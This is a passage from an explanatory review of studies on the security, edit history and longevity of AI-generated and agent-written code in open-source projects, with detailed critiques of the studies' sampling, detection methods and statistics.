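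The most common findings in ChatGPT's JavaScript suggest that the programs might be web servers. Schreiber and Tippe's list includes uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400), allocating resources without limits (CWE-770) and failing to restrict repeated login attempts (CWE-307). CodeQL attaches all three numbers to a single check, which looks for web servers that accept unlimited requests. CWE-400 was also the sixth most common category in AI code in the April version of the Mao study, but it wasn't among the top ten for human code.

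A small web server can trigger this check, but a file that draws a menu can't. If people often ask ChatGPT for small servers, and the randomly chosen human-written files from the same projects mostly do other jobs, AI code will have more of these alerts even if people writing those servers would also have left out the limit.

In C, AI-involved files had slightly more alerts overall but about twice as many high-severity ones. Most of the sample is Python and JavaScript, so the C figures are based on much less code. The Ruby rates are so low that they may come from a handful of alerts.

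The mix of languages can also distort the overall averages, because alert rates range from below 1 per KLOC in Ruby to about 20 in Python. Each human control matches its AI file in language but not always in length. If the human files were much shorter in one language than in another, the two groups would have different proportions of code in each language.

### Passwords and keys left in code

Programs often need a password or key to use a database or an online service. Programmers should store these separately, because anyone who can read a public repository can copy a password from its code. For the April version, Mao and colleagues counted several kinds:

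| Per 10,000 lines (April) | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 0.703 | 1.02 |
| Simple passwords | 0.512 | 0.811 |
| Access keys and tokens for online services | 0.194 | 0.098 |
| Private encryption keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Per line, human files had more passwords, while AI-involved files had about twice as many access keys and more than three times as many private keys. The average file lengths imply about 5.1 million lines in the AI group and 7.0 million in the human group. At those sizes, the AI-involved files would have contained roughly 99 access keys and 11 private keys, and the human files roughly 69 access keys and 4 private keys. With so few private keys, one careless project could account for most of the difference between the groups.

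The difference in access keys may come partly from mislabelled programs that contact AI tools. A few dozen such files containing keys would be enough to create the gap.

Many of the passwords may be harmless. Mao and colleagues call a password simple if it is short, contains only letters or only numbers, or includes a variation of the word "password". Programmers often use such values as placeholders in examples and tests. A working key to a paid service is usually a more serious leak, but the counts don't show which keys worked.

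### Tracing known vulnerabilities

Another approach is to start with confirmed vulnerabilities and check whether a person or AI wrote the faulty code. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, which are public records of known vulnerabilities. It also covered files changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Starting with confirmed vulnerabilities avoids counting unused variables as security problems, but the researchers had to guess which code came from AI.

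To identify AI-generated code, the study combined five existing detectors designed for ordinary text. One detector picked out the clearest AI examples, and a weighted vote of all five decided the rest. The study tested this system on human-written code from 2008 to 2010 and code from 11 language models. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Judging by the published accuracy figures, the detector recognised about 72% of AI files and wrongly flagged about 29% of human ones. In the GitHub repositories, it flagged 25% of Java files, fewer than the roughly 29% it would be expected to flag by mistake if people had written them all. Wang and colleagues also put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

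The detector's false alarms also make it unclear how many of the vulnerabilities came from AI. It attributed fewer than a quarter of them to AI, but because it labels 29% of human-written code as AI-generated, it could have done so even if people had written all the vulnerable code.

Wang and colleagues report that AI and human vulnerabilities were about equally severe, with medians of 7.0 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale. Because so many labels are wrong, both groups probably contain a lot of human code, which would make them look similar even if their severity differed. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. This difference may only reflect which languages the detector tends to flag. It labelled 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written but only 27% of C files, and TypeScript is mostly used for web applications.

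The results also conflict on whether AI tools do more harm than good, so the study can't settle the question. In the comparison by language, AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it repaired. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. In the analysis over time, AI repaired more than it introduced.

### The same tasks written by people and by AI

Improta and colleagues also looked for security flaws in their laboratory pairs, where they knew who had written each function. They used Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns directly in the source code and can work on a function without the rest of its project. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding:

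| Language | Human | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Java, every model did clearly worse than people. DeepSeek-Coder's figure is high mainly because its functions often printed debugging information or wrote sensitive data to log files. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 13,419 findings for command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in human code. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's setup, because a programmer could call a function in the project that already runs commands safely, while the model had to write its own.

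Human-written C code had the most high-severity findings, at 13,565, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for the OpenAI model. Most of the findings in the human code involved memory errors, such as writing more data into a space than it can hold. The AI versions had fewer of these but more race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which operations run.

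However, the human C functions were also about twice as long. Dividing by the average length gives approximate rates per KLOC:

| C code | High-severity findings | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI model | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 5.8 |

By this measure, human C code is no longer the worst. Counting per function is fairer if both versions do the same job, but the shorter AI versions may omit part of that job. Qwen's C results also look better than they should because 16% of its outputs were empty or invalid, and Semgrep can't detect flaws in those.

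Improta and colleagues used other tools to look for general defects, and a single rule again had a large effect on the counts. Human Python code had 429,247 findings and ChatGPT's had 185,110. But 202,259 of the human findings came from one rule against using parts of a class marked as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000.

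All the models often left inputs unused. Qwen's Python functions had about 213,000 unused inputs, compared with 27,000 in the human versions. The researchers gave each model the first line of the human function, including its list of inputs, but the description didn't always explain every input. Code that didn't use an unexplained input would get a warning, even though the human programmer had chosen the inputs.

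Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. They chose 600 tasks from those where at least two of the earlier models had produced code with several findings. Claude's functions were about as long as the human ones in Python and Java and somewhat shorter in C. The number of general defects was similar, with 933 in Claude's code and 947 in the human code.

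Semgrep still flagged more of Claude's functions than human ones for security problems (30.2% versus 22.7%). The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. High-severity findings were significantly more common in Claude's code only in Python, where they appeared in 15 of Claude's 200 functions and 3 of the human ones. The study selected tasks on which earlier models, but not necessarily humans, had done badly, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks.

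## Commit size, timing and later edits

Mao and colleagues also used each project's history to examine how programmers add AI code and what happens to it afterwards. They asked five questions:

- When do programmers make commits that contain AI code?
- How large are those commits?
- How often do people change or revert the code afterwards?
- Who makes the later changes, and how soon does a second developer take over?
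- Does the code need more fixes, or take longer to settle down?

The study counted later activity over 7, 30 and 90 days. A later commit counts as a fix if its message contains a word such as "fix" or "revert". Code counts as settled if nobody changes the file again within 90 days. A handover is when a different developer changes the code.

| April version | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Commits outside working hours | 37.2% | 35.8% |
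| Commits within 30 days of a release | 62.2% | 69.4% |
| Merge commits | 12.6% | 0% |
| Average time to handover | 28.28 days | 11.23 days |

AI-associated commits were smaller than human ones. In the first week, people edited AI and human code about equally often. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI code had more edits, more people working on it and slightly more fixes, and it took longer to stabilize.

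Mao and colleagues conclude that programmers use AI for small, local changes and avoid it shortly before a release. In their reading, AI-generated code causes little trouble at first, but a minority of it needs repeated work later.

### The same figures in July

Mao and colleagues draw the same conclusions in the July version, and report exactly the same figures in its text for working hours, releases and handovers, although they had replaced the human controls and dropped the AI code that had no match. New samples could easily produce similar averages, but they are very unlikely to produce identical pairs of figures for all three measures. Either the text still contains old numbers or the commit analysis still uses the old sample. Either way, the agreement between versions is not evidence that these results hold under the stricter choice of controls.

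The July version also drops a useful check. In April, Mao and colleagues ran the paired tests once for each of the two controls. In July they used only the first control for commits, so readers can't see whether the second would have produced a different result.

### Working hours and releases

AI commits fell outside working hours only slightly more often than other commits, by 14 per 1,000, and there was no consistent difference in weekend work.

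The 7-point gap for releases is larger, but it could appear because programmers labelled more AI code in periods when their projects released less often, rather than because they avoid AI when a release is near. If a project publishes a new version every month, every commit is within 30 days of a release, whichever tools people use. If it later switches to two versions a year, most commits aren't. A better test would compare how close to the release AI and human commits came within the same release cycle.

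### Are AI commits smaller?

The April table lists an average of 92.85 files changed per commit but only 24.70 lines churned. Editing a file's text changes at least one line, so a commit that edits 90 files should have at least 90 changed lines. Renamed files and images can be exceptions, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The two measures probably count different things. For example, the file count may cover the whole commit, while the line count covers only the file that contains the AI code or its control. The line count would then be a poor measure of the commit's size.

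An average of 92.85 files is also far from a typical commit. Part of the reason may be that Mao and colleagues started from pieces of code and then looked up the commits, which favours large commits. If a project began with one commit of 100 files and then had 100 commits that each added one file, the average commit would have added about 2 files. But a file picked at random would have an even chance of coming from the first commit, so the average commit found this way would have added about 50.

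This affects both groups, though perhaps not equally. Programmers often publish existing work in one large first commit, and a randomly chosen human-written file may well come from such a commit. Someone who adds a ChatGPT function two years later will usually do so in a much smaller commit. AI commits would then look small and local even if people who wrote a single function themselves at that stage made commits of the same size. Comparing only commits that add one new function would remove much of this bias.

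At Google, the typical AI-written change was larger than the typical human one. The size of AI-written changes seems to depend heavily on the tools and on how researchers find the changes.

### The missing merges

A merge commit joins two lines of development, usually when a maintainer accepts a pull request. About one in eight AI-associated commits was a merge, but none of the thousands of human controls was. The procedure for choosing controls must have excluded merges, deliberately or not. Even if only 1% of human commits were merges, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing none.

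The higher share of merges, which Mao and colleagues list among their findings about collaboration, is better evidence that they selected the two groups differently.

The merges also distort the comparison of size. Git's log normally lists no line changes for a merge, because the changes already appear in the commits being joined. If the researchers counted merges as zero lines, an average of 100 lines for the other AI commits would fall to about 87 with merges included. If they compared each merge with the previous state of the main project, the merge would include everything on the branch, perhaps weeks of work by several people. Leaving merges out of both groups would avoid having to choose between these methods.

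Some merges may be in the AI group because GitHub's search finds the file that contains a comment, not the commit that introduced it. Al Mujahid and colleagues therefore traced each comment back to that commit. Without this step, researchers might use a recent commit unrelated to the AI code. They would also start counting later edits too late and miss any repairs already made.

### Is the extra work really delayed?

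The clearest commit result is that people edited AI code more over 90 days. The claim that the extra work comes *later* is harder to support, because the 90-day count includes everything in the 7-day count. Suppose that 1,000 pieces of human code receive 20 edits a week and 1,000 pieces of AI code receive 30, at a steady rate:

| Total edits after | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 | 30 | 10 |
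| 30 days | 86 | 129 | 43 |
| 90 days | 257 | 386 | 129 |

If AI code needed 50% more edits than human code from the first day, with no delay in the extra work, a study would still find "no clear difference" after a week and "a significant difference" after three months. The difference of 10 edits after a week could easily be chance, while the difference of 129 after three months is much easier to detect. To show a delay, Mao and colleagues would have to count the edits from day 8 to day 90 separately and show that the gap between AI and human code was proportionally wider than in the first week.

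File length could explain some of the extra edits in April. AI-involved files were about a third longer than human ones, so they would have received about a third more line changes even if people were equally likely to change any line. The July sample is better matched on length, but its controls come from stable periods, which could make the AI code look more heavily edited.

Code that is edited more often is also more likely to have a fix among its edits. If 15% of all commits have "fix" in the message, code with one later commit has a 15% chance of a fix, and code with three has a 39% chance. The slightly higher rate of fixes in AI code may therefore add little to the finding that it had more edits. The word "fix" is also only a rough guide to bug fixes, since "Fix typo in heading" would count as one, while "Use the correct tax rate" might not.

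Mao and colleagues first posted the paper less than 90 days after the sample ends, so follow-up is incomplete for some of the newest code. This would mostly lower the count for recent AI code, so it can't explain why that count was higher.

### A minority of cases

Later edits are rare in both groups, and the typical piece of code had none. Mao and colleagues infer from the low averages that the extra work on AI code is concentrated in a small part of it. But if most code never changes, the edits to human code must be concentrated too. An extra 20 edits per 1,000 functions could mean that 20 more functions were edited once each, or that one function was edited 20 times. Only the first case would suggest that AI code goes wrong more often. The share of code that was later edited and the number of edits to that code would distinguish the two cases.

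Other studies disagree about how rare later edits are. Al Mujahid and colleagues found a later change for over a third of their AI-assisted blocks. They followed each block's position as people added or removed lines above it, so a change elsewhere in the file didn't count. They also set no 90-day limit, which left more time for changes. Grewal and colleagues, cited in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, found later changes to only 2.5% of the ChatGPT snippets they studied in GitHub projects. The definitions and periods differ too much for either figure to serve as a benchmark for the Mao study.

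### The handover result

On average, another developer changed AI code after 28 days and human code after 11. This is the largest gap in the commit results, but it is not statistically significant in the April version's paired tests. The adjusted p-value is 1.000 with the first control and 0.333 with the second, both above the 0.05 threshold.

A mixture of projects could produce such a gap even if AI had no effect. Suppose a second developer changes code after an average of 5 days in a busy project and 40 days in a quiet one, whether AI or a human wrote it. If the quiet project accounts for 65% of these changes to AI code and 20% of those to human code, the overall averages are about 28 days for AI code and 12 days for human code. Comparing code within each project would show no difference.

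The paired tests don't prove that handovers are equally fast, however, because they may have too few usable pairs to detect a difference. Code has a handover time only if a second developer changes it, so a pair is usable only if both the AI code and the human code were changed this way. If second developers changed 5% of the AI code and, independently, 5% of the human code, only one pair in 400 would qualify.

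Under a rule in the July version, a result that is significant for the whole groups but not for the pairs counts as a difference that weakens after matching. The April handover result fits that description, but the July version still presents slower handovers as one of its main findings and suggests that AI code stays with its first author longer before more people work on it.

### Fourteen days in 151 projects

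The July version reports more later edits, whereas Xiao, Fan and colleagues found no general rise in rework after projects started to mention AI tools. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's shorter follow-up, which was only 14 days for each change.

Xiao and colleagues were testing a claim by GitClear, a company that analyses code changes. In 2024 GitClear reported that programmers were redoing more of their recent work, and blamed AI tools for "downward pressure on code quality". It measured this by churn, the share of changed lines that someone changes again or reverts within two weeks. In the Mao study, churn instead means the number of lines changed.

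To test the claim, Xiao and colleagues took 151 projects whose developers had mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot, leaving out five that banned such tools. They treated the first mention as the date a project adopted AI, and compared the 360 days before it with the 360 days after. They calculated the two-week share for both files and lines.

| Average per commit | Before first mention | After |
|---|---|---|
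| Files changed again within 14 days | 17% | 6% |
| Lines changed again within 14 days | 68% | 50% |

Both shares fell, although the effect size for lines was negligible. Significant falls were also more common than significant rises within individual projects, by 89 to 30 for files and 87 to 33 for lines.

The percentages are puzzling because, in a commit that changes one file, the share of lines changed again can't exceed the share of files. The line average could be higher if many commits combined one large, frequently edited file with several small ones that nobody changed again. But GitClear's figure for lines in 2024 was only 5.7%, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

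Rework often declines as a project matures, so a fall after the first mention doesn't show that AI caused it. Xiao and colleagues therefore fitted separate trend lines to each project's weekly figures before and after the first mention and looked for a sudden break between them, a method called regression discontinuity. Among the 149 projects with enough data, 26 had a significant break for files and 30 for lines. Rework rose at the break in 15 of the 26 and 15 of the 30, and fell in the rest. Most projects had no clear break, which suggests that the falling averages mainly continued earlier trends. Some real breaks may have been missed, since a project could qualify with only five weeks of data.

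Repeating the analysis with false adoption dates hardly changed the results. This supports the conclusion that there was no general rise. It also suggests that the first mention of an AI tool may not mark a real turning point, perhaps because programmers had already been using the tool without mentioning it.

The study also reports, on thin evidence, that generating new code leads to more rework than other uses of AI. Among 84 projects that used AI to generate code or related material, rework in files rose significantly in 10 and fell significantly in 6. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven among 16 projects would occur about 45% of the time. Only 14 projects used AI to improve existing code and only 3 for maintenance, so there is little to compare with.

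Developers' words give a better idea of why people return to AI code. Xiao and colleagues found 13 cases in which a developer mentioned code from an AI tool and then changed it. Nine were bug fixes. In two others, a developer deleted comments the tool had written, and in another, a developer reverted a commit made with ChatGPT's help. In the last, a developer disabled Copilot code and warned that Copilot might have the wrong axis pointing up. People are more likely to mention the tool when it has caused a problem, so these cases don't show how often AI code needs repair.

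### What each period can detect

The two studies differ in what they measure as well as in length of follow-up. Mao and colleagues follow particular pieces of AI code, while Xiao and colleagues measure all commits in a project, most of which may contain no AI code. If people redid 10% of human lines and 20% of AI lines within two weeks, and AI wrote 5% of the lines, the figure for the whole project would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. Xiao and colleagues could easily miss a change that small, so their study doesn't rule out extra rework on the AI code itself, even within 14 days.

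A seven-day window is long enough to catch problems that appear as soon as somebody runs the program, such as a missing file or a failed test. It also includes edits that finish a feature committed in stages. A 14-day window adds many of the faults that colleagues find when they start using the code. After 30 days, users of a project with monthly releases have had time to report problems, and after 90 days programmers may have had to extend the code or connect it to something new. Some faults take longer than 90 days to appear. For example, a faulty leap-year calculation that ChatGPT wrote in March 2025 might go unnoticed until February 2028.

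A longer period also includes more edits that have nothing to do with faults. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new functions need a repair, and people make 15 of those repairs within two weeks and the rest within 90 days. If they also make five ordinary changes a week, repairs are 60% of all edits after 14 days but only 24% after 90. The 90-day count therefore includes more of the slow problems, but any given edit in it is less likely to be a repair. Researchers can get around this by classifying the reason for each later change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) looks specifically at bug fixes and other corrections after maintainers merge agent and human contributions.

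## How long AI-written code lasts and whether its faults are fixed

Studies that follow merged code from coding agents disagree about whether it lasts as long as human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on how researchers measure survival. In its data, code from Copilot and similar agents tends to last somewhat longer than human code. Code from one agent, Devin, can appear to last longer than human code, about as long, or not as long, depending on the method. The evidence on faults is more limited, because the largest study of them includes no human code for comparison.

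### Lines, warnings and debt

Line survival is how long a line stays in a project before somebody changes or deletes it. A warning persists if a static analysis alert that a commit introduced still appears in the latest version of the project. Technical debt is the extra future work created by choices that save time now, such as copying a block of code instead of writing a shared function. Nobody can measure that work directly, so researchers measure warnings, complexity or duplication instead.

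Suppose a coding agent adds this file to a shop's software on 1 March:

```python
def delivery_cost(weight):
    currency = "GBP"
    rate = 4.5
    return weight * rate
```

The table follows the last line through four later commits, using three methods:

| Date | What the commit does | By line number | By identity, any change | By identity, structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Adds two import lines at the top | Changed | Intact | Intact |
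| 2 April | Moves the file to another folder | | Intact | Intact |
| 3 June | Renames `rate` to `price_per_kg` | | Changed | Intact |
| 15 July | Puts the calculation inside a condition for heavy parcels | | | Changed |

The line lasted 9, 94 or 136 days, depending on how its lifespan is measured. A program that checks line 4 finds different code there on 10 March, although nobody changed the calculation. Tracking the line by identity means using Git to find the same text after it moves. A structural change alters how the function computes its answer, not just its names, values or layout.

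The unused variable `currency` would produce a warning that persists until somebody uses or deletes the variable. The warning also disappears, without anyone fixing the fault, if the team deletes the whole file.

How long code lasts doesn't prove how good it is. A line can last for years because it is right or because nobody runs that part of the program, and people change good code when requirements change, such as when a shop changes its prices.

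### How many warnings remain

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* covers 302,579 commits with AI signatures in 6,299 GitHub repositories that each had at least 100 stars. The commits came from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They introduced 484,366 warnings, of which 89.3% concerned maintainability, 6.0% correctness and 4.7% security. All the warnings were in 9.1% of the commits, which averaged more than 17 each.

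The researchers could follow 464,900 of the warnings to the latest version of each project, and 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. In one project, a programmer took only hours to repair code that silently ignored every error. In another, an undefined variable that would crash the program lasted 42 days. A web request with no time limit, which Devin wrote in December 2024, was still there when the study ended.

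| Age of warning | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of warnings still present doesn't fall with age, as it would if programmers cleared them up at a steady pace. This suggests that most of the warnings that disappear do so early, though each age group comes from a different mix of projects. Early disappearance may have little to do with repair, because the study counts a warning as resolved if somebody deletes or rewrites the file. It also scans every branch, so some warnings may come from experiments that never reached the main version.

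The overall share of warnings still present may depend on a few commits with very many warnings. Two researchers checked 99 of the warnings by hand, and the accuracy rates they report imply that 48 were still present, about twice the overall share. Such commits could have caused this gap by skewing either the hand-checked sample or the full one.

By February 2026, the number of surviving warnings had passed 100,000 and was rising fast. But more than half of the tracked warnings were less than three months old, so growing use of AI would have raised the total even if programmers had been clearing warnings as quickly as before.

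AI commits also removed 439,817 maintainability warnings and introduced 432,748, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. The counting rule slightly favours removal, because a new warning counts only if it is on a line that the commit changed, while a warning that disappeared counts wherever it was.

The researchers left out human commits because they couldn't be sure any were free of AI, so the study can't show whether 22.7% is high.

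### Reverts in the first 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests opened by agents with those opened by people. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 from agents and 4,027 from people. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commit messages indicating that someone had undone a change.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
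|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Kraishan concludes that studies should treat the agents separately, because averaging them would hide a gap this wide.

The revert rates are only roughly comparable. All the human pull requests come from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, but fewer than a third of the agent pull requests come from those repositories. Codex's low rate could therefore partly reflect the projects that used it. The search also checked only the file that each pull request changed most, and it flagged any revert of that file. A pull request would apparently count as reverted even if someone undid another person's change to the same file a month later.

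Kraishan also measured follow-up work by counting later commits to that file per 100 lines in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Nearly all of this gap comes from the size of the pull requests. A typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and a typical human one 52, so three later commits to each would give rates of 0.6 and 5.8. Before the counts were divided by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

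### Following 644,177 lines

Rahman and colleagues took their pull requests from AIDev, the dataset Kraishan used, so the two studies aren't independent. They started with 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. After removing third-party and machine-generated code, they followed the remaining 644,177 lines, all merged before August 2025, until the end of that year.

The study divided the agents into two groups. It classed Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as "human-supervised" because a programmer directs them to some degree. The second group contains only Devin, an agent to which people hand over whole tasks.

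By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 20.1% of the lines written by supervised agents, 21.5% of Devin's and 25.0% of those written by people. The researchers compared the groups using hazard ratios. If people change 10 of every 10,000 intact human lines on a typical day and 12 of every 10,000 intact agent lines, the hazard ratio is 1.2. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer than human code. A line that was still intact when the study ended counts as having lasted at least until then.

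The researchers then varied nine choices that earlier studies had made differently. The baseline in this table compares code across all repositories, follows each line by identity and counts every line once. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Method | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Third-party and generated code included | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Sample of at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | **0.67** | 1.29 |
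| Same sample, followed by line number | **0.77** | 0.99 |
| Each pull request counts equally | **0.72** | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts equally | 0.83 | **1.56** |
| Only structural changes count | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Comparison within the same repository | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Within the same repository, structural changes only | **0.72** | about 1.17 |
| Only pull requests with eight months of history | Too few | 1.70 |

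For supervised agents, every ratio is below 1. For Devin, they run from 0.39 to 1.70.

### Which lines count

Tracking lines of code by line number produces many false changes. In the sample, 64.5% of human-written lines appeared to have changed when tracked by number, compared with 29.0% when tracked by identity. A hand check of about 300 lines found that only 36% of the changes reported by line number were real, compared with 99% of those found by identity. The false changes affected human code more than Devin's, which made Devin's code look better by comparison.

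Third-party code has a larger effect. Programmers often copy a library into their project, or commit files that a tool has generated, and later replace the whole file. About 96% of such lines in this dataset were in human pull requests, and most were in a single file. Including them raises the share of changed human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%. This makes agent code seem to last far longer than human code, but the increase doesn't reflect how well anyone programmed.

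One very large pull request also distorts the result for Devin. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them. Because those lines make up 41.7% of all Devin's lines, they lower its ratio to 0.90 when every line counts equally, compared with 1.19 when every pull request does.

Both ways of counting are valid. Maintainers who want to know how much of the added text will last should count lines, while those who want to know what to expect from the next pull request should weight each pull request equally. A study that reports only one figure can easily mislead readers about the other.

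Requiring a longer follow-up changes the result for the same reason. Requiring eight months of history removes 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one to pdfme, and the ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.70. When the researchers removed the same pull requests but followed the rest for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72. The rise therefore came almost entirely from removing those pull requests, rather than from Devin's code starting to fail after five months.

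### Which changes count

The baseline counts both reformatted and rewritten lines as changed. Among changed lines that the researchers could classify, 14.2% of Devin's changed only in names, values or layout, compared with 7.0% for supervised agents and 5.8% for people. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic style check, and only 17 of them changed in structure.

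Counting only structural changes didn't reverse any result, but it made one difference statistically significant. Within the same repository, people were about 28% less likely to change the structure around a line written by a supervised agent than around one written by a human. When all changes were counted, this difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Same projects, and the role of chance

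Devin's code appears in only 31 of the 215 repositories, and these have a median of 9 contributors, compared with 4 in the rest. A project with more contributors may change all its code more often. Comparing Devin's lines only with human lines in the same repository removes this problem but leaves little data. In that comparison, Devin's code changes at 1.06 times the human rate, with a 95% range of 0.41 to 2.08. With so few projects, the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

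The method for calculating uncertainty matters most for Devin, because one run of an automatic formatter can change 500 lines at once. If the baseline treats lines from one repository as related, the 95% range for Devin is 0.43 to 1.89, which is too wide to show whether its code lasts longer. If it treats every line as independent, the range narrows to 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that the code does last longer.

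Rahman and colleagues combined the choices into 88 analyses. In 22 of them, they compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories. The number reporting that Devin's code changes sooner depends on how they grouped the lines:

| Lines treated as related | Analyses in which Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 22 |
| Those in the same pull request | 9 of 22 |
| Those in the same repository | 3 of 22 |

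To see how often chance alone would produce at least three such results, they shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. About 35% of the shuffles did, so three such results are not evidence of a real difference.

The result for supervised agents passes this test. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed sooner in one, and shuffling the labels rarely produced that many results in its favour. The effect comes mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same 53 repositories. The separate estimates for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are too uncertain to show a difference.

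This doesn't establish that Copilot writes better code. People may give it simpler tasks, and reviewers had already rejected the pull requests they disliked. An estimated 5.5% of the human pull requests showed signs of AI help, although accounting for this didn't change the direction of the results.

This finding is compatible with the extra edits over 90 days in the Mao study, because survival measures only the time until a line's first change, while a count of edits includes every later change too. The timing is harder to reconcile, because Mao and colleagues suggest that the extra work on AI code comes late. In the survival study, slightly more agent lines than human lines had changed after 30 days, and after about two months more human lines had changed, though neither difference is reliable.

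### Are the changes repairs?

Xia and Miller tracked lines of code in 182 repositories. Rahman and colleagues report that the study found agent code changed at about the same rate as human code but was corrected more often (hazard ratio 1.49). That would be more worrying than a high overall rate of change, but the finding depends on correctly separating repairs from other changes.

Rahman and colleagues tested two ways of classifying commits on a set of 5,303. One was a set of rules that looked for words such as "fix" in the commit message. The other used three language models, which read the message and the changed code. They compared the results with a person's classifications of 618 commits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the rules scored 0.38 and the models about 0.7. Two people who classified the same 100 commits scored 0.68 with each other, so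 the models did about as well as a second person.

The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines wrongly counts as a repair under the rules because its message starts with "fix:" and mentions fixing a failed check. The commit mostly changed the layout. The Mao study's count of fixes probably includes commits like this one.

After correcting for the models' mistakes, the researchers estimate that repairs made up 24.0% of the commits that changed supervised agents' code, 24.4% of those that changed Devin's and 23.6% of those that changed people's. These shares don't measure faults per line, but they give no sign that people return to agent code for repairs unusually often. When the researchers applied Xia and Miller's design to the lines in their own data, the ratio for corrections was 0.68 with the word rules and 1.37 with the language models, and neither was statistically significant.

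People did most of the later work on agent code, making 87.7% of the commits that changed it. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. Devin typically changed its own code after about three days, often to continue the same task, and Copilot after six weeks. Even in the first week, when agents were most active, people opened about 70% of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code.

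### Whole projects before and after agents

Technical debt can also build up without any single line being at fault, for example when a function gains one special case after another. Researchers can look for this by comparing whole projects before and after the projects adopt agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to ask whether instruction files such as CLAUDE.md make a difference.

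The researchers first studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies to develop a scale for how thoroughly teams set up their tools. Two thirds of the repositories (294) had no such setup. Of the instruction and settings files that teams had added, 73.8% never changed after the first commit.

The results on code quality come from a different group of 509 open-source projects that had adopted agents, 273 of which had committed files of this kind. The researchers focused on projects where an agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace, because the effects were different in projects that had already used an AI editor.

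As in the study of Cursor by Hao He and colleagues, the method is difference-in-differences, but the effect here is a ratio. Suppose complexity grew by 68% in projects that adopted agents and by 10% over the same months in similar projects that didn't. Then

1.68 / 1.10 ≈ 1.53,

so the estimated effect of adopting agents is a rise of 53%. The researchers calculated this separately for projects with and without the files:

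| Estimated effect of adopting agents | Without files | With files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, with deeply nested conditions counting more than simple ones. A project's total normally rises as it grows, but growth doesn't obviously explain the gap here, since the projects with instruction files had the larger estimated rise in lines added.

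Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the result hypothesis-generating because the files were not randomly assigned. Difference-in-differences can estimate what happened when projects adopted agents, but careful teams may simply be more likely to have the files. Projects with the files were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55, and had more than four times as many pull requests. Their programmers may also have used better models. The researchers looked for the files at the end of the study period, so some teams may have added them only after months of using agents.

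The gap between 53% and 27% could also be due to chance. Each rise is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference, though this is only a rough check because both estimates use the same comparison projects. A firmer answer would require an experiment that randomly assigned instruction files to some projects and not to others.

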